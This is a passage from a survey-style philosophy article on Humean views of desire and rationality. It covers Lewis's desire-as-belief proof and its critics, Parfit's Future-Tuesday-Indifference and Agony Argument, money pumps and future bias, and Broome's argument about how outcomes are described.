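Bradley and Stefánsson reject Invariance itself. On the usual interpretation of Jeffrey's theory, V(A) measures how welcome the news that A is true would be. If you are already certain of something, it isn't news, so its value should be neutral. Someone almost certain to survive the day won't be excited to hear that she will, although she would be devastated to hear that she won't.

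If the neutral point is 0 and you think your friend has a 50 per cent chance of recovering from an illness, the news that she will recover might be worth 2 to you, and the news that she won't, −2. If you come to think the chance is 90 per cent, and you care as much as before about the difference between the two outcomes, the good news is worth 0.4 and the bad news −3.6. The difference is still 4, and the average, weighted by your credences, is still 0. As you approach certainty that she will recover, the value of the good news approaches 0.

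Lewis could answer that this change comes only from moving the scale each time you learn something. If he assigns fixed values to complete possible worlds, as the proof does, then learning A leaves V(A) unchanged. Stefánsson notes in *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability* that several notable philosophers have held the Invariance assumption. Lewis argued for it on the grounds that a complete possibility includes the truth about what is good, so a change in our opinions about goodness shouldn't affect the value we give that possibility. If pain were the only good and we were all about to suffer horribly, he says, that would be good, although he gives this possibility almost no credence. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that his argument requires claims about their own value, and that an anti-Humean can refuse to accept that such claims exist.

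Giving up Invariance doesn't save the simple thesis in a form many anti-Humeans would want. When your friend recovers, the value of her recovery moves to the neutral point, and by the thesis your credence that her recovery is good must move there too. If you were nearly certain that it would be good, you would have to become much less certain as soon as it happened. Bradley and Stefánsson avoid this by letting the content of claims about degrees of goodness change as the scale moves, while the ranking of worlds from better to worse stays fixed. They make the same adjustment to Broome's formula, because otherwise it would bring Invariance back. So their solution also uses something like Hájek and Pettit's shifting Å.

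Another possibility is to restrict what a person can learn. Williams doubts that anyone can always learn purely factual information without changing her views about what is good. The news that "A or Å" is true is particularly strange, because it mixes fact and value. Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, describe agents whose credences about facts are independent of their credences about values, and show that the thesis and Invariance can both hold for such agents, whatever purely factual news they receive.

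This result applies only when Å is a purely evaluative claim. The claim that the pirates' anger would be good isn't purely evaluative, since it depends on whether Stanley lied. Bradley and List accept that the thesis is most defensible for complete descriptions of the facts and may fail for less specific claims. That brings them close to Broome, who also connects desire with the goodness of complete outcomes.

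### Whether the proof contains a mistake

Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on ‘Desire as Belief’*, accepts Invariance but thinks the proof is unsound. Let H be the claim that something good happens. It would certainly be good if something good happened, and it would not be good if nothing did. So, by the thesis, V(H) is 1 and V(not H) is 0. Using Jeffrey's averaging rule and Invariance, Campbell derives V(A) = P(H given A), and therefore

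P(Å) = P(H given A)

He concludes that P(Å) is really a conditional credence, so Lewis was wrong to treat A and Å as two separate claims that can be true or false in any combination, as they are in the table above. If P(Å) already assumes A, then learning A will not change it, and independence will always hold.

It is unclear whether any such claim as Å exists. In his earlier work on conditionals, Lewis argued that no claim can have a credence that always equals the conditional credence of one thing given another. If Lewis is right, Campbell has found a second way of refuting the thesis. Campbell replies that this would be a different argument from the one he is criticising, and that its soundness is controversial. But he has only shown what Å would have to be like if the thesis were true, and an opponent of the thesis can accept this and conclude that there is no such Å. To rescue the thesis,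 Campbell has to explain how a person can believe Å when its credence doesn't behave like credence in an ordinary claim.

If we drop Å and keep the rest of Campbell's result, we get a view that Lewis didn't try to refute. He called it Desire by Necessity:

V(A) = P(G given A)

Here G is the claim that something objectively good happens, and G is the same for every rational agent. This is Broome's formula with only two degrees of goodness. Lewis considered it a simple and unproblematic form of anti-Humeanism, but he was arguing against a different form. This one implies that rational people with the same credences must want the same things, while the anti-Humeans he was discussing allow them to differ. He thought that Huw Price's proposal, V(A) = P(Å given A), turned out to be the same view. So the proof doesn't refute one of the most ambitious anti-Humean positions, and Humeans need another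 reason to reject it.

### How much of anti-Humeanism the proof touches

Lewis said he was defending the Humean theory against "one sort of opponent", but Bradley and Stefánsson doubt that even this opponent has to reject the theory. Smith's Humeanism, for example, allows rationality to require a certain desire of anyone who has a certain belief. The desire-as-belief thesis conflicts with the Humean theory only if it is about what beliefs and desires are, not just how they fit together in a rational person.

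Piller adds that the proof would refute too much. It doesn't depend on what "good" means, so we can read Å as the claim that A would best serve the agent's own aims. Most Humeans would expect a reflective, rational person to want what she believes to be best in this sense, but the proof seems to rule this out. (Bradley and Stefánsson note that a Humean might reply that such a person is always certain about what would satisfy her.) Piller's solution is to treat degrees of goodness as expectations, which change with the evidence. Anti-Humeans can use the same solution.

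Byrne and Hájek suggest that the proof may apply only to extremely idealised agents, or that decision theory may not be able to express what anti-Humeans mean. The first suggestion matters for theories about real people, who don't have exact credences in every claim or update them perfectly. The second has some force as an objection to using numbers, but avoiding numbers isn't enough by itself, because John Collins proved in 1988 that a non-numerical version of the thesis conflicts with plausible rules for changing one's beliefs. Like Lewis, he assumed that Å stays the same.

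Nagel, Darwall and May don't claim, or need to claim, that when a belief produces a desire, the strength of the desire must equal the person's confidence in a fixed claim about goodness. Roberta might become more confident that the boycott is right without wanting to hand out leaflets any more than she did, and her desire could still come from that belief.

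## The case that some basic preferences are irrational

Lewis's proof and Sinhababu's evidence about feelings concern what moves people, and leave open whether it can be irrational to want something for its own sake. Hume thought that a passion can be criticized only when it comes with a false belief or a bad choice of means. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes imaginary people who make neither mistake, and argues that their preferences are irrational anyway.

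### Future Tuesdays

Parfit's best-known example is a man who cares a great deal about how his future experiences will feel. He cares equally about every part of his future, except that he never cares about pains or pleasures that will fall on a future Tuesday. Parfit calls this Future-Tuesday-Indifference. The man would choose a very painful operation next Tuesday over a much less painful one on Wednesday. When Tuesday arrives, he minds the pain as much as anyone would.

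Parfit rules out anything that might excuse this choice. The man knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt much more and that he will be the one who suffers. His indifference is simply a fact about him, not the result of superstition about Tuesdays, and he knows that the days of the week are only a convention. He isn't planning badly either, since the Tuesday operation best fits his current preferences.

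The man can explain his preference for agony on Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday only by saying that the agony will be on a Tuesday. Parfit thinks this is no reason, and concludes, "Preferring the worse of two pains, for no reason, is irrational." He objects to the preference itself, whether or not it conflicts with the man's other preferences.

Parfit uses "irrational" to mean "open to rational criticism", which is a matter of degree. He compares this to moral criticism, which an act can be open to without being wicked. Some Humeans refuse to call any desire irrational, but he thinks this difference is trivial if they agree that some desires give people no good reason to act.

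Parfit is tolerant of strange desires. Some people love cold showers and others hate them, and many can't bear the sound of squeaking chalk, but he thinks nobody is irrational for liking or disliking a sensation. Lenman found a desire to put parsley on the moon baffling, but Parfit calls it "an excellent whim". He even defends couples who leap off a cliff at the height of their ecstasy because they want their lives to end at the best point. A person who chooses the worse of two pains may also be able to defend the choice, for instance as penance or as a way to make himself tougher, but the man with Future-Tuesday-Indifference has no such defence.

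### Arbitrary lines

Since nobody is like this man, Parfit adds two cases that are closer to ordinary life. Most people care more about the near future than the distant future. Parfit imagines someone who cares equally about everything in the next twelve months and half as much about everything after that. This person would choose three weeks of pain thirteen months from now over two weeks of pain eleven months from now, because three weeks at half weight count as only a week and a half. It may be defensible to care gradually less about pain as it gets further away, but it is much harder to see why a pain 53 weeks away should matter half as much as one 52 weeks away.

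The other case is Within-a-Mile-Altruism. A man gives generously when a fire or flood hits people less than a mile from his home, but won't help people a mile and a quarter away. He cares much less about people more than a mile away, and he didn't adopt the limit to keep his giving under control.

Parfit objects to drawing a line where nothing relevant changes. A stranger's suffering is the same on both sides of the mile, just as pain is the same on Tuesday and Wednesday. He thinks a person who cared about nobody else would be deplorable but perhaps not irrational, and that it is not irrational to care more about one's own community.

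It is harder to say what makes a line arbitrary. *Examples of Irrational Desires* (2007), a blog post defending Parfit, drew the objection that it would then be irrational to prefer redheads to blondes. Its author replied that this is a taste, like preferring chocolate to vanilla. Tastes aren't open to criticism, but someone who prefers chocolate has a good reason to choose it. Future-Tuesday-Indifference isn't a taste, because pain on Tuesdays feels no better to the man than pain on other days.

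Another reader went further, objecting that if it is arbitrary to leave out Tuesdays, it also seems arbitrary to care about your own happiness and not other people's, or about happiness and no other emotion. The most uniform attitude would be to care equally about every outcome, which amounts to preferring nothing. The author answers that some distinctions do matter, and that the difference between happiness and misery is surely one of them. That is plausible, but it means the pattern of a person's preferences can't show on its own that they are arbitrary. We also need to know which differences are worth caring about, and a Humean will ask where that knowledge comes from.

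### Reasons from the objects of desire

Parfit answers that facts about the things we want, or want to avoid, give us reasons to want or avoid them. These reasons are normative, and Parfit (2001) doesn't think the idea of a normative reason can be explained in other terms. In *Reasons and Persons* he had already argued that our reason for doing something is seldom that we want to do it. For example, someone may read a book because it is witty, or because it explains the causes of the First World War. He accepted then that such a reason might still depend on a desire, since someone who doesn't want to know the causes of the war may have no reason to read about them.

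In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit goes further and argues that desires never give us reasons. On what he calls an objective theory, facts about the object of a desire give us reasons to have it, and our reasons for acting come from those reasons. What agony is like, for example, gives everyone a reason to want to avoid it. On a subjective theory, a person's reasons all depend on what would fulfil his present desires or aims, or those he would have after thinking carefully about the facts. Chappell notes in *Parfit's Ethics* that on the most straightforward subjective theories, nobody can rationally evaluate the desires themselves.

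Parfit also distinguishes two ways of being rational. People are procedurally rational if they deliberate well, which includes imagining the effects of their choices fully, judging probabilities correctly and avoiding wishful thinking. They are substantively rational if they also want what they have strong reasons to want. Hume's followers recognise only procedural rationality, and the man with Future-Tuesday-Indifference may do very well by that standard. Parfit thinks he is not substantively rational, because he fails to respond to a reason the pain gives him.

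### The man with the radios

Warren Quinn used the example of a man who compulsively turns on radios to ask whether desires can justify anything. The man doesn't want to hear music or the news, or to get rid of the silence, and turning on radios isn't a means to anything else he wants. He seems to have no reason at all to turn on the next one, although he has what Smith would call a desire to do it. Quinn concludes that a disposition to act can't justify an action by itself, and that the person must see something good in what he is doing.

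This is a good argument against anyone who thinks that desires are dispositions and that every desire gives a reason. Few Humeans need to hold both claims. They can say that only some desires give reasons, such as those that survive full information, or they can say, as Sinhababu does, that a real desire also involves pleasure. If the man were delighted whenever a radio came on, he would have a reason to turn one on. Parfit could reply that this reason comes from the delight and not from the disposition. The disagreement then moves to pleasure and pain, where Parfit thinks his case is strongest.

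### The Agony Argument

Parfit thinks one of his arguments against subjective theories is decisive. Sobel (2011), in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, calls it the Agony Argument. It runs roughly as follows.

1. Everyone has a reason now to want to avoid future agony, and to try to avoid it.
2. Someone might have no present desire that avoiding future agony would serve, even after ideal deliberation.
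3. If a subjective theory is true, that person has no reason to want to avoid the agony.
4. So subjective theories are false.

A subjectivist might reply that such a person is impossible, because nobody is in agony unless he strongly wants it to stop. Parfit agrees that a person in agony will want it to stop, but says that he may not care about it beforehand, as with the man who has Future-Tuesday-Indifference. Parfit adds that subjectivists cannot appeal to what this man will want on Tuesday, because on their theories only present desires give reasons.

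Subjectivists might dismiss such an unusual person, but Parfit (2017), in *Responses*, says that his main objection doesn't depend on this example. Suppose that everyone wants to avoid future agony, and that you remember what it was like to be burnt. On a subjective theory, this memory gives you no reason to want to avoid being burnt again. You merely happen to want to avoid it. Parfit finds this incredible, and thinks that if even agony gives us no reason to care about it, nothing does.

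### Sobel's reply

Sobel accepts that we all have a reason to avoid future agony, but he thinks a desire-based theory can explain it. He starts from Parfit's concession that pain is bad because the person dislikes the sensation, not because of the sensation itself. Parfit also holds that we have no reason to like or dislike the sensations we do. So Parfit's own account of why agony matters rests on an attitude that people happen to have.

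Parfit denies that such likings and dislikings are desires, because desires can be about the future and we can fulfil them, but we can only like or dislike a sensation while we are having it. Sobel replies that there are many kinds of desire, so these differences show at most that likings aren't desires of one particular kind. Liking one taste more than another seems to be much the same as preferring, for its own sake, the experience of it. Subjectivists give most weight to desires that are accurately informed about their objects, and people are seldom better informed about anything than about what they are feeling now.

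Sobel proposes the Reasons Transfer Principle to explain how Tuesday's agony could give the man a reason today. According to this principle, if a person will later have a reason to get something, he has a reason now to make it easier to get. During the operation the man will desperately want the pain to stop, so he has a reason today to choose the milder operation on Wednesday, whether or not he now cares about that pain.

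Parfit might object that subjectivists can't impose this requirement on someone who doesn't care about his future desires. Sobel thinks subjectivists already impose similar requirements. They hold that a person's desires give him reasons even if he doesn't care whether they do, and that his preferences should be transitive, meaning that if he prefers A to B and B to C, he should also prefer A to C. The Transfer Principle applies only if he is going to care about something, and it doesn't require him to care about any particular thing.

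One difficulty for the principle is Nagel's view that if reasons transfer from a person's future to his present, they should also transfer from other people to him. Sobel answers that the man who will be suffering next Tuesday is the same person as the one choosing today, and a stranger isn't. It is less clear what to say about someone who knows he will become vicious and want to torture people. Sobel admits that cases in which a person now rejects his future values need more discussion.

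Parfit could say that a theory with the Transfer Principle is no longer subjective, since it gives people reasons to have certain desires. Sobel would then give up the name but keep the theory, on which all our reasons still ultimately come from attitudes that we have no reason to have. Parfit's *Responses* suggests that he and Sobel are not far apart on this point. Parfit is willing to call someone an objectivist if they think we have reasons to fulfil our future desires, whether or not we care about them now, and he tells one critic that if this is her view, they may have no serious disagreement left.

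Sobel's reply therefore seems to succeed against the Agony Argument, though it somewhat weakens the Humean view of rationality, because the man with Future-Tuesday-Indifference is now open to criticism for ignoring what he himself will want. But the reply gives no ground for criticising the man who cares only about people within a mile of him, since the pain of people farther away will never be his. To criticise him, Parfit needs reasons that don't depend on anything the man feels, now or later, and the Agony Argument doesn't show that such reasons exist.

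### Smith on fitting desires together

Smith's position lies between Hume's and Parfit's. He accepts the Humean theory of motivation but thinks some intrinsic desires are open to criticism. He rejects Parfit's idea of a reason that nobody can analyse, and bases the criticism on how well a person's desires fit together. When people reason about ethics, they look for general principles that make sense of their particular judgements, and they revise the principles or judgements that don't fit. Philosophers call this the search for reflective equilibrium. Smith thinks similar pressure towards generality and unity applies to at least some intrinsic desires. He has argued that the man with Future-Tuesday-Indifference fails this test, since concern for pain on every day is more unified than the same concern with Tuesdays left out.

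Parfit objects, first, that Smith assumes what a subjectivist denies. If we call it arbitrary to care less about a pain because it is on a Tuesday, but not because it is milder, we are already assuming that mildness is a reason to care less and that the day isn't. Second, in reply to Julia Markovits, Parfit argues that coherence doesn't justify desires the way it may justify beliefs. Beliefs conflict when they can't all be true, whereas desires conflict when we can't fulfil them all, as when someone wants to save one person's life and another's sight but can do only one. Wanting both isn't irrational, and neither is caring about several very different things that no single principle explains.

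Smith replies that Parfit shows at best that some intrinsic desires are exempt from this pressure. He may be right, but he needs a way to tell which desires are exempt, and it is hard to see how he could do that without deciding which differences matter.

### Whether rational agents would agree

In *The Moral Problem*, Smith saw a further gap in his account. Two people could each have fully general and unified desires and still want different things. If what is desirable depended on which desires a person happened to have, morality would be relative. So he added that a desire is free from criticism only if everyone whose desires were free from criticism would share it. He required agreement among all possible fully rational beings, because agreement among actual people might be an accident, even if everyone alive wanted only pleasure.

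Smith argued, optimistically, that rational people would come to agree about what is desirable. As people argue about this, they drop opinions they can't support, and a rational person's desires change to match. Smith expected both opinions and desires to converge as religion lost its influence and people became better at critical thinking.

Smith now thinks that this argument fails, and explains why with two invented philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon. Both are excellent philosophers who take full account of each other's arguments. Shinger becomes a utilitarian, who thinks we should produce as much well-being as possible, while Shcanlon concludes that morality consists of principles people could justify to one another. If they started from different premises, careful reasoning may only have made each of them more consistent. To know whose premises were bad, we would already have to know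 what is desirable, but the argument relied on agreement among rational people to show that anything is desirable. In 1994 Smith blamed such failures to agree on group-think or intellectual arrogance. He now admits that he couldn't say what counts as either without assuming the right answer.

He still holds that certain desires are rationally required. His new argument starts from what an agent is. A parasite is a thing that feeds on a host, so we can rank parasites by how well they do it. An agent is a thing that forms beliefs and acts on them to satisfy its desires, so we can rank agents too. The best agents robustly do what they have reason to do, meaning that they would still do it if circumstances were somewhat different.

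Smith then compares two accounts of the ideal agent. On a Humean account of normative reasons, she needs only accurate beliefs about means, self-control, and general, coherent desires of whatever kind. But her success is fragile, because she may want something today that ruins her chances of getting what she wants next year, and other people may get in her way. On Smith's preferred account, every ideal agent also wants for its own sake that everyone have the ability to gain knowledge and satisfy their desires, and wants not to interfere when they use it. Agents like this don't sabotage themselves or one another, so their success is more robust. Smith infers that anyone who lacks these two desires is open to criticism, whatever else they want. This conclusion rejects the Humean view of rationality but is compatible with his Humean theory of motivation.

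A Humean is likely to resist the step from robustness to criticism. Living among considerate people makes it easier for anyone to get what she wants, but that gives her a reason to want other people to be considerate. It isn't obvious that she is a worse agent for not being considerate herself, especially if she is powerful enough to have little to fear from them. Smith says that even the powerful would fail if circumstances were a little different, but some might accept that risk. He postpones arguing that his account is better than every alternative, and he concedes that it leaves the content and weight of the two desires very vague.

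If the argument works, it goes further than Parfit did in 1984, because it makes the one-mile altruist open to criticism, along with the person who cares about nobody else, whom Parfit was willing to call merely deplorable. It deals less fully with indifference to pain on future Tuesdays. Smith, in *Parfit's Mistaken Metaethics*, argues that agony differs from ordinary pain because it stops people from thinking and acting properly, so anyone who wants to protect those abilities must want to avoid agony on every day of the week. This makes agony bad as an obstacle, which seems to miss most of what is wrong with it. The argument also doesn't cover pain that is merely unpleasant. If a man prefers an hour of bad toothache on Tuesday to a minute of it on Wednesday, and could think and act well enough through either, the two required desires give him no reason to change his mind.

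Smith also no longer holds that rational agents must share all their intrinsic desires. Apart from the desires to help and not to interfere, he now allows people to build their lives around whatever they happen to want, and he thinks he was wrong to say that such desires must not be arbitrary. He can now criticise the man with the toothache only on the ground that a concern for pain that excludes Tuesdays is not general or unified enough.

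## What consistency alone rules out

A Humean about rationality can't criticise the man with the toothache for ignoring a reason that his pain gives him, but she can still ask whether his preferences are consistent. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), Broome distinguishes extreme Humeans, who think people can rationally have any set of preferences, from moderate Humeans, who think some preferences can't rationally go together. Moderate Humeans usually use decision theory to work out which preferences conflict. In *Rational preference* (1996), Dreier thinks that if Humeans are right about practical rationality, decision theory must play a very large part in their account.

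### Three conditions

Standard decision theory has three main conditions on preferences.

- Completeness: given any two options, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
- Independence: if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a gamble that might give her A to an otherwise identical gamble that might give her B.

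Completeness makes all the options comparable, and transitivity ensures that at least one of them is ranked no lower than any other, as Morris and Ripstein explain in *Practical Reason and Preference*.

These conditions restrict the pattern of a person's preferences, not their content. Someone can satisfy them by assigning any numbers at all to the possible outcomes and always choosing the highest number, or the highest average when chance is involved. She can compare any two options because she can compare any two numbers. Her preferences are transitive because "greater than" is. And if A has a higher number than B, replacing B with A in a gamble always raises the average.

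So she meets all three conditions, whatever numbers you wrote down. If you gave 10 to nothing bad happening, 5 to the destruction of the whole world and 0 to a scratched finger, her preferences are consistent even though she would rather face a one-in-ten chance of the end of the world than a one-in-ten chance of a scratch.

Consistency conditions rule out some patterns of preference. *On Whether to Prefer Pain to Pass* (Dougherty 2011) describes Jones, who prefers chocolate ice cream to strawberry, strawberry to vanilla, and vanilla to chocolate. She has a pint of vanilla. A trader gives her strawberry in return for the vanilla and a little money, then chocolate for the strawberry, and finally her vanilla back for the chocolate. Jones likes each trade, but she ends up with the same ice cream and less money. Philosophers call this a money pump, and many take it to show that preferences like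 hers are irrational.

### Two versions of the man who ignores Tuesdays

Whether a trader could do this to the man with Future-Tuesday-Indifference depends on what happens to his preference when Tuesday comes. According to the blog post *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), the philosopher Sharon Street distinguishes two ways of imagining him. He might be indifferent only to Tuesdays still in the future, so at midnight on Monday he starts to care and regrets what he has arranged. Call him the switching man. Or he might have the same preferences every day, including Tuesday. Call him the steady man.

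Suppose the switching man has a dental appointment on Wednesday that will cause him one unit of pain, and that he would pay up to £2 to avoid a unit of any pain he cares about. On Monday a trader offers, for £1, to replace it with an appointment on Tuesday evening that will cause a hundred units. The man doesn't yet care about Tuesday's pain, so he accepts. On Tuesday morning he does care about it, so he pays the trader another £1 to restore the Wednesday appointment, which spares him 99 units. He again has one unit of pain to come on Wednesday, but he is £2 poorer, and the trader can make the same offers the following week.

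The man can avoid this loss by thinking ahead. If he knows on Monday that he will swap back on Tuesday, he can see that accepting the first offer would cost him £2 without moving the pain, so he turns it down. Even so, on Monday he would pay a little extra for a contract that stopped him from swapping back, and on Tuesday he would do anything to get out of it. Street describes the earlier and later stages of such a person as being at war with each other.

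*A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* discusses pumps that work even on people who think ahead by reasoning backwards from the last choice. These pumps are designed for people with circular preferences like Jones's, and the switching man's preferences aren't circular. On Monday he ranks every option by one set of numbers, in which Tuesday's pain counts for nothing, and on Tuesday he ranks them by another. He meets all three conditions each day, because they apply to a person's preferences at one time.

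The steady man accepts the trader's first offer and refuses the second, because on Tuesday morning he still doesn't care about that evening's pain. He pays £1 and suffers a hundred units of pain to avoid one. He has got what he preferred on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, even though the bargain looks terrible. To show that he has lost anything except the £1 he was glad to pay, we would have to count Tuesday's pain as a loss to him, which assumes the point in dispute.

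Parfit's other cases divide in the same way. The person whose concern halves after twelve months chooses a longer pain just beyond that limit over a shorter one just inside it. Once both pains are less than a year away, he would pay to switch to the shorter one. A person whose concern falls by the same percentage every month never reverses like this, because the relative weight of any two dates stays the same. According to Greene's *Rationality and Success* (2013), economists often accept a bias towards the near future if it doesn't lead to reversals, while most philosophers who discuss it consider it a defect anyway. The man who helps only people within a mile of his home is also consistent, at least while he lives in the same place.

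### Hoping that the pain is over

The switching man is strange, but most people have a preference that reverses in much the same way. Parfit imagines waking up in hospital, not knowing whether he has had a painful operation. Patients have it without anaesthetic and are then given a drug that makes them forget it. The nurse knows that he is one of two patients, but not which. Either he had a ten-hour operation yesterday or he will have a one-hour operation later today. Parfit hopes that he has already had the ten-hour operation, as most people would, although it means more pain in his life as a whole. But if asked before either operation, he would have chosen the shorter one.

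Philosophers call this preference future bias, and many consider it obviously rational. For a long time it also seemed harmless, because nobody can exchange future pain for past pain. Dougherty found that it can harm someone who also dislikes risk, meaning someone who will always accept a slightly worse result on average to narrow the gap between the good and bad outcomes, as people do when they buy fire insurance.

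In his example, you go into hospital on Monday with an equal chance of having either of two courses of surgery, and the surgery again causes amnesia. On Monday and on Wednesday, someone offers you a pill that changes how long Thursday's pain will last.

| | Early course | Late course |
|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 4 hours on Tuesday, 1 hour on Thursday | 3 hours on Thursday |
| Effect of Monday's pill | 29 minutes less pain | 31 minutes more pain |
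| Effect of Wednesday's pill | 30 minutes more pain | 30 minutes less pain |
| Effect of taking both | 1 minute more pain | 1 minute more pain |

On Monday the early course is the bad outcome, since it means five hours of pain instead of three. The first pill narrows the gap from two hours to one and adds only a minute of pain on average, so you take it. When you wake on Wednesday, you don't know whether you have had surgery. The early course is now the good outcome, because four of its five hours would be behind you. The second pill narrows the gap between the outcomes and adds no pain on average, so you take it too. Whichever course you are on, the two pills together give you an extra minute of pain and no benefit.

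Thinking ahead doesn't help, because on each day you prefer to take that day's pill whatever you do about the other one. You would rather refuse both than take both, but you never get to choose between those two options.

The switching man is vulnerable to something similar, even if he doesn't mind risk. Suppose he expects 60 units of pain on Tuesday evening and 10 on Wednesday. Monday's offer takes 1 unit off Wednesday and adds 50 to Tuesday. Tuesday's offer, which is open whatever he did on Monday, takes 49 units off that evening and adds 2 to Wednesday. He accepts each offer when it comes, even if he foresees the other, and ends up with one more unit of pain on each day than he first expected. In the dentist case, thinking ahead saved him from the trader only because the second offer undid the first.

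Dougherty (2015), in *Future-Bias and Practical Reason*, gives a case that doesn't involve risk. Victoria cares about an hour of future pain as much as five hours of past pain. On Saturday she decides that five unpleasant hours of clearing rubbish from a riverbank would be a fair contribution. On Sunday, after five hours of work, she notices that those past hours bother her only as much as one future hour would. She concludes that she has not yet made the sacrifice she had in mind, so she keeps going. Dougherty thinks this is plainly irrational. It is, but the fault may lie in how she measures her contribution. She could be glad that the five hours are over and still count them as five.

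### What to blame

Dougherty sees four ways to respond to the pills. We could say that a person who takes them needn't be irrational, or we could blame the dislike of risk, the future bias, or the combination of the two. He hesitantly blames the future bias. He thinks that blaming only the combination would be arbitrary, because the two attitudes don't seem to conflict until we see the example.

*Can We Turn People Into Pain Pumps?* contains a defence of the view that future bias and a strong dislike of risk are irrational only in combination. They may be like Jones's three preferences about ice cream, each of which is acceptable on its own, though the set is irrational. It is hard to see what is wrong with a future-biased person who doesn't mind risk, and the sensible advice is to avoid having both attitudes. This defence fits the Humean view of rationality, and it seems right as far as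 it goes, since an argument that needs both attitudes to produce a loss can't by itself show which one is at fault.

A more radical view is that we can't assess future bias as rational or irrational. Phillips (2021), in *Why Future-Bias Isn't Rationally Evaluable*, starts from the idea that we can assess a preference only if the person could think about both options and compare their value to her on that basis. You can say whether you would rather sit on a round square or stand on a round triangle, but it would be odd to call your answer rational, because you can't imagine either option. Phillips thinks future-biased preferences also fail this kind of test. Comparing pains requires imagining them from the inside, and Phillips argues that nobody can represent the options in the way a future-biased preference requires. If so, we no longer have to explain why it would be irrational to care less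 about the distant future but rational to care less about the past. Many people will find this hard to accept, since Parfit seems to know what he is hoping for.

The disagreement about future bias bears on the switching man. Dougherty considers the suggestion that consistency applies only to preferences held at the same time, since people's political views often change between youth and middle age and nobody calls that irrational. He replies that the middle-aged conservative has rejected her earlier views, whereas a future-biased person approves of each of her preferences at its proper time. By this test the switching man is irrational only if he thinks on Tuesday that he was right not to care on Monday. If he thinks he was wrong, he has changed his mind, and will do so again at midnight. Calling him irrational even then would imply that people who change their politics are irrational too.

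None of this touches the steady man.

### Broome's argument about descriptions

Broome thinks that consistency can't constrain preferences even in the limited way that moderate Humeans want. His example is Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because cities bore him, and visiting Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because turning down the mountains to stay in would be cowardly, whereas turning them down for Rome would just be cultured. His preferences are circular, like Jones's, but they seem quite reasonable.

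The obvious solution is to describe his options more fully. Staying at home after turning down Rome is one outcome, and staying at home after turning down the mountains is another, because only the second is cowardly. Maurice ranks them like this:

home without cowardice > Rome > mountaineering > home with cowardice

There is no longer a circle, so he is consistent.

But anyone can use the same trick. Jones can say that vanilla chosen over chocolate is a different outcome from vanilla turned down for strawberry. She can even deny that the trader cheated her, because the vanilla she ended with isn't, in her view, the outcome she started with. If we can divide outcomes as finely as we like, every pattern of preferences is transitive, so requiring transitivity rules out nothing.

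To prevent this, Broome says, we have to limit which differences count. We could treat two outcomes as different only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other. Or we could let people divide outcomes however they like but require them to be indifferent between outcomes whose differences don't justify a preference. Either way, some preferences count as irrational because of what they are about, which a Humean can't accept. Broome concludes that the moderate Humean "must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean."

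If Broome is right, a single requirement of indifference is enough to show that the steady man is irrational. Suppose reason requires us to be indifferent between a pain on Tuesday and an equal pain on Wednesday. Then he must be indifferent between a hundred units of pain on Tuesday and a hundred on Wednesday. He prefers one unit on Wednesday to a hundred on Wednesday. By transitivity, he must prefer one unit on Wednesday to a hundred on Tuesday, but he doesn't. The argument depends far more on the requirement to ignore the day of the week than on transitivity, and that requirement is the sort of claim that Parfit makes and Humeans reject.

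It is also hard to say which differences justify a preference. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, imagines that Maurice isn't worried about cowardice, but that at home he would watch a documentary about mountains and feel silly because he had refused to climb one. It seems impossible to say whether feeling silly justifies dividing the outcome in two without first deciding whether his preference is rational, which is what the rule was supposed to determine.

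### A Humean reply

The best reply is that Maurice can't choose what he cares about just to make himself look consistent. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou 2018) argues that the theory applies only once the description of the options includes everything the person cares about. Maurice may care only about where he goes, or he may also care about being a coward, but he can't claim that both descriptions are complete. If he cares only about where he goes, his preferences are irrational.

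What Maurice cares about is a fact about him, and a Humean can look for evidence of it. If he minds being a coward, he should feel ashamed when he turns down the mountains, and relieved if the trip falls through before he has to decide. Dreier also suggests asking Maurice whether he would prefer staying at home to mountaineering if staying at home weren't cowardly. He could never actually face this choice, but if he says no, his preferences are circular after all. If Jones admits that she cares only about flavour and money, she can't deny that the trader has left her worse off.

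Filipović objects that this lets in too much. His example is Herb, who prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because of peculiar feelings about each pairing. Herb could pass Dreier's test, and he cares about the pairings, so a description of what he prefers would have to include them. But Herb is supposed to want only a higher return. If so, his feelings about the pairings are irrelevant to that aim, and a Humean can criticise him for choosing bad means. If he does care about the pairings for their own sake, he is very odd, but no odder than someone who would rather see the world destroyed than have a scratched finger, and Humeans already accept that such a person can be rational.

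Filipović would give up the fine descriptions and accept that transitivity is required in only some kinds of decision. The Humean reply keeps transitivity for every decision but concedes part of Broome's argument. No pattern of choices is irrational by itself, because there could always be someone who cared about the differences that make it consistent. We can use consistency only to show that a person's choices don't fit what she actually cares about. That is enough to criticise Jones if flavour and money are all that matter to her, but not the steady man, who does care which day his pain falls on.

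## The case that a consistent preference cannot be irrational

The steady man never cares about pain on a Tuesday, even while he is feeling it, and his preferences are consistent. To criticise him, we would have to say that he is ignoring a reason to care. But he may have no such reason on the account that Bernard Williams (not the Williams who discussed Lewis's proof) gives in *Internal and External Reasons* (1981).

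### Reasons and existing motives

Williams distinguishes two ways to understand the claim that someone has a reason to do something. On the internal reading, the claim is false unless the action would serve some motive the person has. On the external reading, it can be true whatever the person's motives are. In a story by Henry James, for example, Owen Wingrave's family insist that he join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers, but Owen hates everything about military life. His family could admit that nothing he cares about would lead him to enlist and still say there is a reason for him to do it. Williams thinks external claims like this are false, or incoherent, or a misleading way of saying something else.

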